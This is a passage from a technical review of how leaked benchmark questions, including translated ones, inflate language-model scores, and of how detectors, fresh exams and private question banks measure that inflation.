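| Perplexity and Min-K% | Probability of each token in a text | Familiar wording, with or without the answer | Simple or common wording |
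| Original against paraphrase | Probability of each token | Wording memorised well enough to outweigh the fluency of the paraphrase | Clumsy paraphrases |
| Finishing the question | Text output only | Wording that the model can recite | Regulations and stock phrases that appear in many places |
| Order of the questions | Probability of each token | The benchmark's own file, usually only if it appeared several times | Files that group related questions |
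| Order of the options | Probability of each token | Copies from any site that keep the benchmark's option order | Options with a natural order, such as rising numbers |
| Options only, including OPD | Answers, preferably from a base model | Questions seen together with their answers | Options that give the answer away, and lucky guesses |
| Rewritten questions | Answers only | Reliance on the original wording | Rewrites that change the question |

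## Can leaked questions help a model in another language?

Suppose a model was trained on the acid-and-alkali question in Chinese, with its answer of 9 to 1, and is then tested on an English version. If the model can recall the answer from the English wording, the leak inflates its English score.

Leaked questions could affect scores in other languages in two ways. Training on Chinese or Korean exam questions might raise a model's score in English or in a third language such as Hindi, and training on an English benchmark such as MMLU might raise its scores on translations of that benchmark. The main experiments imitate the first route, while *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) describes the second as still poorly characterised.

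### Training on translated test questions

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated the test sets of three English benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MathQA) into seven languages. ARC-Challenge tests school science, and MathQA has about 3,000 maths problems with mostly numerical options. The researchers then continued training two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, on one test set in one language at a time, going through it 36 times. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on the original English questions.

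| Language of the training questions | Llama 3: MMLU | Llama 3: ARC | Llama 3: MathQA | Qwen1.5: MMLU | Qwen1.5: ARC | Qwen1.5: MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 39.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 63.7 | 89.5 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 | 76.1 | 69.4 | 90.4 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 61.8 | 88.1 |
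| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 89.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 62.0 | 52.6 | 77.2 |

Training on a translation of MMLU always raised the English score, by 1.4 to 17.4 points. The Spanish questions gave nearly half the gain that the same training achieved in English. The Chinese questions gave about 21% of that gain for both Llama and Qwen, and the Korean questions gave 13% for Llama and 5% for Qwen.

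Yao and colleagues suggest that training in European languages carried over better because those languages share more pieces of words, or perhaps more concepts, with English. The translations into Asian languages may also have been worse. The team used Llama 3 8B to translate the questions to save money, and a model learns little from a garbled question. They attribute the erratic results on ARC, where half of the 14 models trained on translations scored lower than the original models, to poor translation.

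The experiment lacks a control in which the same models are trained on translated questions that were not in the test. Some of the gains may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and this control would show how much.

There is less evidence on the second direction. Yao and colleagues also tested the Llama models on MMLU in all the languages. The model trained on the English questions scored 98% in English but averaged only 52% across the language versions, the second-lowest average in the comparison. The model trained on the French questions had the highest average. An English leak may therefore inflate the English score much more than the scores on translations, which would make a model look worse in other languages by comparison.

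*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines a related effect in machine translation. The model Bloomz had trained on FLORES, a translation test with the same sentences in hundreds of languages. Training on some language pairs inflated its scores on pairs it had not seen, as long as the target language was the same. The model had already seen the correct translations and only had to recall them when given a different source language. A model that has seen an exam question only in Korean and is tested on it in English has no English answer to recall, so its task is harder.

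### Would a detector notice?

Yao and colleagues tried three existing detectors on their models. The first, Oren and colleagues' test of the published question order, flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the roughly two false alarms expected by chance. But it also missed four of the six models trained on the English questions, so translation may not be the reason it failed. The second detector, which has the model fill in a hidden option, didn't work in English either.

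The third detector is more informative. It gives the model a question and checks whether the model then writes the original answer options. For Llama on MMLU, the match rate rose from 10% to 73% after training on the English questions, so the detector worked well on an ordinary leak. After training on translations, the rate was only 2% to 5%, so the detector failed completely on a translated leak.

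Yao and colleagues then built a test that depends less on wording. For each question, they replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions. The options for the Lorenz curve question might then include "9 to 1", the name of a dynasty and the correct statement about the Gini coefficient. The altered question should be very easy for a model that understands it, but a model that has memorised all the right answers may choose a wrong option because it has learned every option as correct.

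Before the extra training, Llama scored 26 points higher on the altered MMLU questions than on the originals. After training on the Chinese questions, it scored 18 points lower on the altered version than on the originals, and after training on the Korean ones, 21 points lower. On ARC, many of the contaminated models scored about 26% on the altered questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such scores would be expected if the models rated all four options as equally likely to be correct.

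The size of the fall is a poor measure of score inflation, though. Training on the German MMLU questions raised Llama's English score by only 1.4 points, yet its score fell by 36 points when the questions were altered. Training on the English questions raised the score by 34 points, but altering the questions lowered it by only 17. The test also missed one case, Llama trained on the German ARC questions, although that training had barely changed the model's English score.

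Outsiders also usually can't compare a model with a clean version of itself, because they have only the released model. Yao and colleagues applied the test to 12 released models and named Phi-2 as a likely case of contamination on MMLU, because its score rose by only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 scored 23.8% on the original questions, no better than guessing. A model that had memorised the answers ought to have done better, and Phi-2 may have failed to follow the test format.

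### Arabic questions, English scores

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four open models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions. They then tested the models in English. Three of the models have under 2 billion parameters, and the fourth, Mistral, has 7 billion. The last column of the table gives the paper's measure of consistency across languages.

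| Model | English accuracy (%) at 0 → 10 → 50 → 100% exposure | Same answer in three languages (%) at the same levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 → 58.0 → 60.0 → 69.0 | 23.9 → 28.3 → 31.0 → 30.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 → 56.0 → 56.2 → 58.1 | 9.0 → 57.4 → 79.9 → 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 → 38.1 → 38.9 → 43.1 | 17.6 → 38.0 → 52.6 → 34.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 → 24.4 → 26.1 → 28.4 | 27.4 → 42.6 → 72.3 → 85.1 |

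English accuracy rose at every step for all four models, but recall of the translated questions probably explains only part of this. Llama made half its total gain after training on a tenth of the questions. For recall to explain this under the formula $p + c(1-p)$, Llama would have had to carry 73% of the answers in that tenth over into English, but only 15% when it trained on the whole set. More likely, some extra training of any kind helped a model that started not far above guessing. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions differ in the amount of training as well as in exposure. Gemma started below the 25% that guessing would give, so it may have gained just by learning to answer in the right format.

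Mistral's results are the best evidence for a real effect. The model started well above chance and gained 11.3 points, most of them between half and full exposure.

A second benchmark, XQuAD, showed no consistent effect. Two models improved steadily, Qwen's score fell and then rose, and Mistral's collapsed at full exposure. XQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so memorization should matter less.

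The detectors again found little. Min-K%++, the refined version of Min-K%, had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so the test questions and the comparison texts probably differed in some other way. The detector was not run on the clean models, which could have settled this. The other detector shuffles the options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model responds with the letter from the original order. It gave a strong signal only for Llama.

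### Why agreement between languages is weak evidence

Abbas and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers across languages instead. They ask each question in English, Arabic and French and compute

$$\mathrm{CLC} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all three languages}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

If a model guessed independently each time, its second and third answers would each match the first with probability 1/4, so all three would match 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. All four models were above this, and consistency was higher at every level of exposure than with no exposure.

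However, the measure also counts agreement on wrong answers. A model that always picks B would have a consistency of 100% and an accuracy of about 25%. Gemma at full exposure looks similar, with 85% consistency and 28% accuracy. Unless its accuracy was much higher in the consistency test, it gave the same wrong answer in all three languages to more than half the questions.

Strong models often give the same answer across languages because they answer correctly. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly in each of the three languages must give the same answer in all three for at least 70% of the questions, even if it has never seen any of them. The 6% baseline is therefore not useful for judging a strong model.

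Consistency also doesn't follow exposure closely. Mistral's accuracy rose the most, but its consistency changed the least, while Llama and Qwen were most consistent at half exposure. Qwen's clean value of 9% is unreliable because it varied by more than 9 percentage points between runs. Abbas and colleagues present high consistency as compatible with contamination, not as proof that a model trained on the questions.

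### What carries over after ordinary pretraining?

Both experiments, like Zhou and colleagues', deliberately add test questions so late in training that nothing afterwards can overwrite them. A model has far fewer chances to memorise a question during ordinary pretraining.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, come closer to that situation. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents about them into the pretraining data of models that they trained from scratch on two languages. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then tested the facts with multiple-choice questions and fitted the equation

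$$\text{accuracy in } A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of an exposure in the other language relative to one in the language of the test.

A page in one language helped very little in another, compared with a page in that other language. For a model with 360 million parameters, it helped 0.9% as much between English and Arabic and 1.9% as much between English and Russian. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. At 5.9%, ten Chinese pages containing a question would help a model answer it in English about as much as 0.6 of an English page.

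Other experiments suggest that the largest models have higher rates than these. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, assuming that models had learned these facts mainly in that language. When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in the original language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 67% of the time. The rate was 65% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 17% to 40% for small open models. Gemini transferred facts better between languages with the same script, and better from Hindi (79% on average) than into it (60%).

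The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Gaber and colleagues measured the value of a single exposure, while Goldman and colleagues tested whether a model that already knew a fact could use it in another language. If a fact appears 1,000 times in Chinese and each appearance is worth 5.9% of an English one, the total is equivalent to 59 English appearances, which may well be enough for a model to learn it. Some of the Wikipedia facts probably also appeared in other languages elsewhere on the web, which would make the carry-over look better than it was.

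Repetition seems to matter a great deal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the pretraining corpus largely explains whether a model recalls it correctly in different languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed 500 chosen facts from Persian text, then continued training a small English model on that text. Most of the facts the model knew in English didn't carry over to Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over at all.

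A famous gaokao question that hundreds of Chinese sites discuss could plausibly help a large model answer the same question in English. A Korean licensing exam question about the spacing of apartment blocks probably would not, unless the model had learned the rule from other sources.

Even when a model can identify a text in another language, it may not recall the details. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 well-known English novels into six languages in which the books had never appeared, including Yoruba and Maithili. GPT-4o named the book and author for 69.4% of the translations, compared with 92.3% of the English originals. But when they hid a character's name and asked for it, GPT-4o got 6.3% right in the translations, compared with 38.6% in English.

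Recognition seems to have depended heavily on names, which carry over in translation. On average across the models, hiding the character's name cut recognition of the newly translated passages from 36.5% to 6.7%. Answering an exam question is more like supplying the hidden name than giving the title, because the model has to produce one specific detail. Multiple-choice options make this easier, since the model only has to recognise the detail.

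### When developers translate the training data

If someone has already translated a leaked question, a model can learn it directly in the other language. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages as pretraining data. They found matches with test questions in 34,969 of the originals, or about 0.02%. (The paper prints 0.0002%, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added.) They left these documents in the released corpus because they considered the risk low. Across the 36 languages, the corpus therefore has more than 1.2 million translated documents that may contain test material.

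Idahl and colleagues checked the risk by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with and without the matching documents, and saw no consistent difference. But they trained it on the English originals and tested it in English, so their result doesn't cover a model that is trained on a Swedish translation of an MMLU page and then tested on MMLU in Swedish. That would be an ordinary leak within one language, even though the question was originally in English.

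Web text is also translated from other languages into English. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) describes a corpus of web text from more than 500 languages with English translations. The text comes from FineWeb2, and Hong and colleagues found about 660 KMMLU questions in its Korean pages. If those pages were translated, a public training set now contains English versions of the questions. A developer could check by translating KMMLU into English and searching the corpus for it.

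### Do numbers carry answers across languages?

A translator has to change nearly every word of a Chinese maths problem, but the numbers and formulas can stay as they are. In the acid-and-alkali question, the numbers 2, 13 and 11 and the ratio 9:1 look the same in Chinese and English. These shared numbers and formulas could help a model connect the two versions.

Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two identical copies of English, with a separate set of tokens for each. Nothing the model learned in one copy carried over to the other, even though the grammar and meaning were the same. When they made each pair of matching tokens share half of its internal representation, the value of an exposure in the other copy rose to 83%. Chinese and English share few tokens for words, but they share digits and most mathematical symbols.

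The MathQA results from Yao and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on the Chinese problems gave 80% of the English gain for Llama and 72% for Qwen, far above the 21% on MMLU. For Korean, the shares were 71% and 68%. These models still did well when the wrong options were replaced with right answers from other problems. The Llama model trained in Chinese scored 91%, so it had connected the problems with their own answers or learned how to solve them, rather than just learning a list of correct numbers.

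That last possibility is hard to exclude. Going through 3,000 problems 36 times may teach a model to handle the types of problem in MathQA, and that skill could carry over to English more easily than a remembered fact. Testing the models on the same problems with different numbers would help to distinguish skill from memory.

If maths leaks do cross languages this easily, it matters how often the same problems turn up in different languages. Chinese school maths already appears in both English training data and English tests. NuminaMath includes translated Chinese school problems, and Qwen's developers test their maths models on gaokao questions in English. If another developer trained on NuminaMath and then used the same gaokao test, any shared question would be a leak within English, and the model would not have to connect it with the Chinese original.

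### A competition benchmark in 55 languages

Olympiad problems travel even more widely than school problems, because international competitions publish official translations. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, whose first author also led the work on KMMLU, used some of them to build MCLM, a benchmark with four parts:

| Part | Source | Languages | Problems per language |
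|---|---|---|---|
| MT-MATH100 | English MATH problems, translated by GPT-4o | 55 | 100 |
| MT-AIME2024 | The US competition AIME, translated by GPT-4o | 55 | 30 |
| M-IMO | International Mathematical Olympiad, official translations | 38 | 22–27 |
| M-MO | National and regional olympiads, in their original languages | 11 | 28–31 |

A model could score higher on the first two parts if it was trained on the English originals. Every problem in the third part has official versions in many languages, so a model tested in Korean may have been trained on the same problem in English, Chinese or Korean. The Chinese problems in the fourth part stay in Chinese, so they don't show Chinese questions reappearing in an English test. They come from an existing benchmark, and the Korean ones come from another, Ko and colleagues' KSM.

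Son and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on the problems. They consider the two olympiad parts especially exposed because those problems were collected from the internet. They also noticed that a small Llama model answered some questions correctly without any visible reasoning, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. They removed no problems because they could not reliably tell which were contaminated.

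Their training data provides another possible route. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to NuminaMath problems, GPT-4o translated the problems and solutions into 14 languages, and they trained their own model, MR1, on the translations. If any of the problems came from the Chinese school section, they had already been translated from Chinese into English, and then perhaps into Korean or Turkish.

Son and colleagues offer two reasons for keeping the benchmark as it is. One is that most models still score low on the olympiad parts. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model they tested, averaged about 30% on M-IMO, or roughly 8 of 27 problems. This shows that models had not memorised most of the answers, but with so few problems, each remembered answer adds almost 4 percentage points.

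Their other reason is that MCLM mainly measures consistency between languages. If a model has seen a problem in one language and solves it only in that language, the benchmark will expose the inconsistency. If it has seen a few versions and solves all of them, they argue, it has shown some robustness across languages. But that robustness may come from memory rather than reasoning. Many of these problems have a single number as the answer, so a model could get every version right by recognising the problem and recalling the number.

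## Do models score lower on exams they cannot have seen?

An exam is fresh for a model if it was first published after the model's training ended, so the model can't recall the answers. If the model does clearly worse on fresh exams than on older ones, it may have memorised some of the older questions. Testers can make this comparison without the training data or the model's probabilities. Because a fresh question has no earlier copy in any language, the comparison also covers leaks in translation, which detectors mostly miss.

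### What else could lower the score?

The new questions may simply be harder. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of old and new questions that a model would answer correctly without having seen them. If it has memorised a share $c$ of the old answers, then

$$\text{fall} = c\,(1-p_{\text{old}}) + (p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}}).$$

The first term is score inflation and the second is the difference in difficulty, but the tester sees only their sum. Scores can therefore fall because the newer exams are harder, even if no questions leaked, while easier exams can hide a leak. A good control would be an older model whose training ended before both sets of exams, because only difficulty could lower its score on the newer set. None of the studies below includes one.

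Exam papers are also short. For scores $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ on $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ questions, the standard error of the fall (roughly, the size of a typical chance difference) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{old}}(1-s_{\text{old}})}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{s_{\text{new}}(1-s_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}}}.$$

If a model scores about 80%, its score on a new 46-question exam has a standard error of at least 6 points, so even a 10-point fall could be due to chance. For a 5-point fall to be twice its standard error, the comparison needs about 500 old questions and 500 new ones.

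New exam papers also resemble old ones, since examiners keep the same syllabus and format from year to year. Practice on past papers raises scores on both, so comparing the scores can't measure the benefit of that practice.

### How far did early models fall?

Zhong and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with AGIEval. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so they scored the model separately on gaokao questions from 2022. They compared these scores with its scores on the full question sets, which include the 2022 questions and so make the difference look smaller. The table separates the 2022 questions from the older ones, whose scores are calculated from the published percentages.

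| Subject | Older questions | GPT-4 (%) | 2022 questions | GPT-4 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 162 | 77.8 | 37 | 73.0 | −4.8 |
| Biology | 152 | 75.0 | 58 | 77.6 | +2.6 |
| Chemistry | 143 | 55.9 | 64 | 42.2 | −13.7 |
| Physics | 195 | 39.0 | 5 | 40.0 | +1.0 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 304 | 49.7 | 47 | 29.8 | −19.9 |
| Maths, fill in the answer | 93 | 19.4 | 25 | 4.0 | −15.4 |

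If GPT-4 had been as accurate on the new questions in each subject as it was on the older ones, it would have answered about 138 of the 236 correctly. It answered 116, a fall of 9 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues describe the falls outside maths as minor, but the one in chemistry does not look minor. The fall in multiple-choice maths is too large to attribute to chance.

Memorisation could explain the maths result if GPT-4 had memorised about 28% of the older answers. If it had memorised the same share in biology, it should have scored about 6 points higher on the older biology questions than on the new ones, but it scored almost 3 points lower. There were only 58 new biology questions, so this mismatch could be due to chance. Still, hard maths and chemistry papers in 2022 would explain the pattern at least as well.

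The 2023 gaokao helps to decide between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on its objective questions (those with fixed answers) and compared the scores with those on GAOKAO-Bench, which covers the exams from 2010 to 2022.

| Model | Change (points) | 2010–2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | −6.7 | 30.8 | 24.1 |
| ChatGLM2 6B | −5.8 | 42.7 | 36.9 |
| Baichuan2 7B Chat | −2.6 | 40.5 | 37.9 |
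| Baichuan2 13B Chat | −2.6 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −2.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | −0.6 | 71.6 | 71.0 |

GPT-4's score fell by at most 2.4 points. If 9 points of its score on the older papers had come from memory, it should have lost most of them again in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks cover somewhat different subjects, but it makes difficulty the likelier explanation for most of the 2022 fall.

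All six models scored lower in 2023, but this is not strong evidence of a leak because they took the same exams, and one hard exam would lower every model's score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to normal variation in difficulty. If GPT-4's small fall roughly reflects how much harder the 2023 questions were, the two ChatGLM models lost another 3 to 6 points that difficulty doesn't obviously explain. They may have memorised some older questions, although a harder exam can also lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Baichuan2's smaller fall is difficult to interpret because its developers released it in September 2023, three months after the exam, and could have trained it on the new questions.

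### Are erratic scores a sign of leaked questions?

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, collected the 2024 gaokao papers as soon as the exam ended and gave them to models released beforehand, including Qwen2 72B, Yi 34B, Mixtral and GPT-4o. These models could not have seen the questions. Release dates are a safer test of this than training cutoffs, which outsiders usually can't check. The models still solved hard questions and failed easy ones, a pattern that looks as if they had memorised the hard ones.

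Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers without knowing they came from AI. At least three teachers marked each question, and the final mark was the average of their marks. Some answers were odd in ways examiners rarely see. One model reached the correct result through faulty steps, another quoted a classical Chinese poem that doesn't exist, and a third copied a whole passage instead of summarising it.

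Lei and colleagues then compared the scores with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability that a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier. The AI scores fitted this curve very badly, with an $R^2$ of −0.23, which means the curve predicted the scores worse than their average would have. Difficulty had little to do with how well the models did, and scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty.

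So erratic performance alone is poor evidence of contamination. It is less certain how erratic the models were, because the difficulty ratings came from human ratings combined with an Elo system rather than from candidates' results. Elo is a method from chess that turns pairwise comparisons into ratings, and language models made some of the comparisons. When Lei and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the length of OpenAI o1's reasoning, $R^2$ rose to 0.10, which is still a poor fit.

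They also report that examiners disagreed unusually often about AI answers, with an "inconsistent score rate" above 32%. This rate is the share of scores more than one standard deviation from the mean, which is about 32% in any normal distribution, so the figure does not show unusual disagreement. The highest rate, 41% in politics, is harder to explain this way, but there is no equivalent figure for students' answers.

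GAOKAO-Eval doesn't compare its scores with scores on older exam papers, so it doesn't measure score inflation. A fresh exam is still useful for a model like WQX, which the team had trained on a special gaokao dataset. WQX scored 84.94% on the past papers in GAOKAO-Bench, but nobody can tell how much of that score is due to learning and how much to memorization.

### Near-perfect scores on a new Korean exam

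The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) is South Korea's university entrance exam. Its writers spend about 40 days in isolation before the exam, without electronic devices. The exam for 2026 admission took place on 13 November 2025. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) gave the exam's maths section to 24 models already on the market. They typed out all 46 questions and began testing within two hours of the exam's release. Each student answers only 30 of the questions, because the other 16 belong to electives they did not choose.

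The table shows some of the results when the models received the questions as text, without figures. The questions were always in Korean, and only the language of the instructions changed.

| Model | Korean instructions (%) | English instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100 | 97.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 95.7 | 93.5 |
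| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 82.6 | 97.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 23.9 |

GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, got full marks in four of the six settings, some of which presented the questions as images or as text with figures. The standard GPT-5 got full marks in one. The paper describes its scores as weighted by the points for each question, but the printed values match the unweighted percentage of the 46 questions answered correctly. For example, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 95.7, which is 44 out of 46. It answered the whole exam for about one US cent.

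These models did not need to have seen the questions to do well on a national maths exam. The result also limits how much contamination could have inflated their scores on older papers. A model that scores 95.7% on a fresh exam could gain at most about 4 points from memorising an old one of the same difficulty. With 46 questions, the model's true rate could be as low as 85%, so a cautious limit is about 15 points. Either way, a high score by one of these models on a past CSAT maths paper mostly reflects real ability. This may not hold for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had much more room to gain, and the result is not evidence about law or history, where a model can't work out the answer from the question.

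Pyeon and colleagues did not test the same models on earlier CSAT papers, so they can't show whether scores fell on the new one. They also go too far in claiming that no model could have trained on similar problems. The number of marks and the answer format for each question number have stayed the same since the 2022 exam, and models train on huge collections of school maths such as NuminaMath. A model can't have memorised the new exam's questions, but it may have trained on thousands of similar ones. Measuring the effect of that training would require a model trained without them.

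The study also shows that factors other than memory can easily change a score. Switching MiniMax M2's instructions from Korean to English raised its score by 15 points, the equivalent of seven questions. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, raised its score from 82.6 to 100. Both changes are larger than any fall in the 2023 gaokao comparison. Comparisons of old and new exams therefore need to use identical prompts and settings, which is rarely possible with older published scores.

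Difficulty mattered much more here than in GAOKAO-Eval. The models averaged 93 to 97 on questions worth two or three points and 71 on those worth four. The contrast with GAOKAO-Eval could be because the models were newer or because examiners had set the points. Maths may also follow human difficulty more closely than other subjects do. Candidates' results were not yet available when Pyeon and colleagues finished the paper.

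### Do models do worse on private questions?

Testers can also use a private question bank, which is a set of unpublished questions for testing models. It can be much larger than a yearly exam, and testers can use it at any time.

The largest example is in Chinese. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 78,009 undergraduate and postgraduate exam questions from Chinese universities. It used a language model to expand these to more than 220,000, for example by turning a question with four options into four fill-in questions, so far fewer than 220,000 are independent. Each test draws 1,000 questions from ten subjects, and GPT-4o marks every answer from 0 to 3. The study tested nearly 60 models over 30 months.

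Six models were checked for contamination with fill-in tests on 1,000 questions from public benchmarks and from the private bank, with three attempts at each. The table shows how many questions each model completed.

| Model | Private bank | C-Eval | AGIEval, Chinese | AGIEval, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 136 | 153 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 76 | 117 | 105 | 66 |
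| o3-mini | 75 | 45 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | 86 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 | 72 | 77 | 55 |

The counts support a weaker conclusion than Zhang, Shen and colleagues' claim that public benchmarks suffer from severe contamination. Five of the six models completed more C-Eval items than private ones, with DeepSeek-V3 completing 136 against 80. But o3-mini completed only 45 C-Eval items against 75 private ones, and both models' differences are too large to be chance. Unless o3-mini had somehow trained on the private questions, some of them must be easier to guess than C-Eval's, at least for that model. Wording could therefore have affected the other models' results as well. On AGIEval's English questions, the six models averaged 85 completions, about the same as the 82 for the private bank. Completing a question also doesn't show that a model knows the answer.

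The paper also compares rankings for six models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of o3-mini. It reports a rank correlation of 0.657 between C-Eval and the private bank, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, but the ranks it prints give 0.60. The paper attributes the disagreement between the rankings to distortion from contamination. With only six models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the reported one has a p-value of 0.156. The result is compatible both with no relation and with nearly identical rankings.

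The ranking changes also don't match the fill-in counts as closely as the paper states. C-Eval ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao two places higher than the private bank did, and the paper says these two had the highest fill-in counts. Claude did, but DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval items than Doubao, and C-Eval ranked it two places lower than the private bank did. Contamination may have changed some ranks, but so may the differences between the two tests in level, subjects and marking.

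Results differed on a Spanish question bank. For *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) built UNED-ACCESS 2024 from 1,003 multiple-choice questions in entrance exams for students over 25 at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university. UNED typically doesn't release the answers. Professional translators produced an English version by hand. The team also selected 2,822 MMLU questions on similar topics and tested 12 models on both sets with the same prompts.

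Some questions have three options and others four, so the team corrected for guessing with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy from guessing}}{1-\text{accuracy from guessing}}.$$

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1.

| Model | Private, Spanish | Private, English | MMLU selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
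| Llama-3 70B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Overall, scores were no lower on the private questions. The 12 models averaged 0.55 in English on the private set and 0.50 on the MMLU selection, and only Llama-3 70B and Gemma-2 27B did worse on the private set. Since MMLU is among the most widely copied benchmarks, this is some evidence that contamination has not greatly inflated scores. But the private questions may be easier, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out, or the models may have seen variations of them. The weakest models did much better on the private set, which suggests that it is easier.

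The two sets ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The team suggests that contamination affects all models similarly. Such a high correlation is unsurprising when the models range from one barely better than guessing to GPT-4o. It also can't show whether all the models' scores are inflated, because it would be exactly the same if every MMLU score were 5 points too high.

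The Spanish and English versions are equally difficult, so their scores can be compared. Any leaked copy is likely to be in Spanish, so a leak should raise the Spanish score more. Five models scored higher in Spanish, but by no more than 0.02. There could still be a small leak if it made up for weaker performance in Spanish or raised scores in both languages.

### How private are the questions?

Real exams are hard to keep secret because candidates have already seen them. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found no systematic collection of solved UNED exams online, but occasionally found PDFs, usually from academies that prepare students, with the right answers marked in pen. Ordinary text extraction would lose the pen marks and keep only the questions, though a model that reads page images might pick up both. LLMEval-Fair's questions also come from exams that students have taken, so keeping the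 bank private doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it. LLMEval-Fair removes the answers and explanations first, so a company that trained on the questions would cause question-only contamination, unless it worked out the answers itself. For future tests, the UNED team plans to add only open models, which it can run on its own machines without sending the questions to another company.

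Zhang, Shen and colleagues have since published their once-private bank of 220,000 questions so that others can reproduce their work. Their earlier results remain valid, because the tested models could not have trained on the published files. For later models, the bank is another public benchmark, and its size makes it hard to keep out of a training corpus. The team plans to keep adding questions, but a future test will be private only if it leaves out everything already published.

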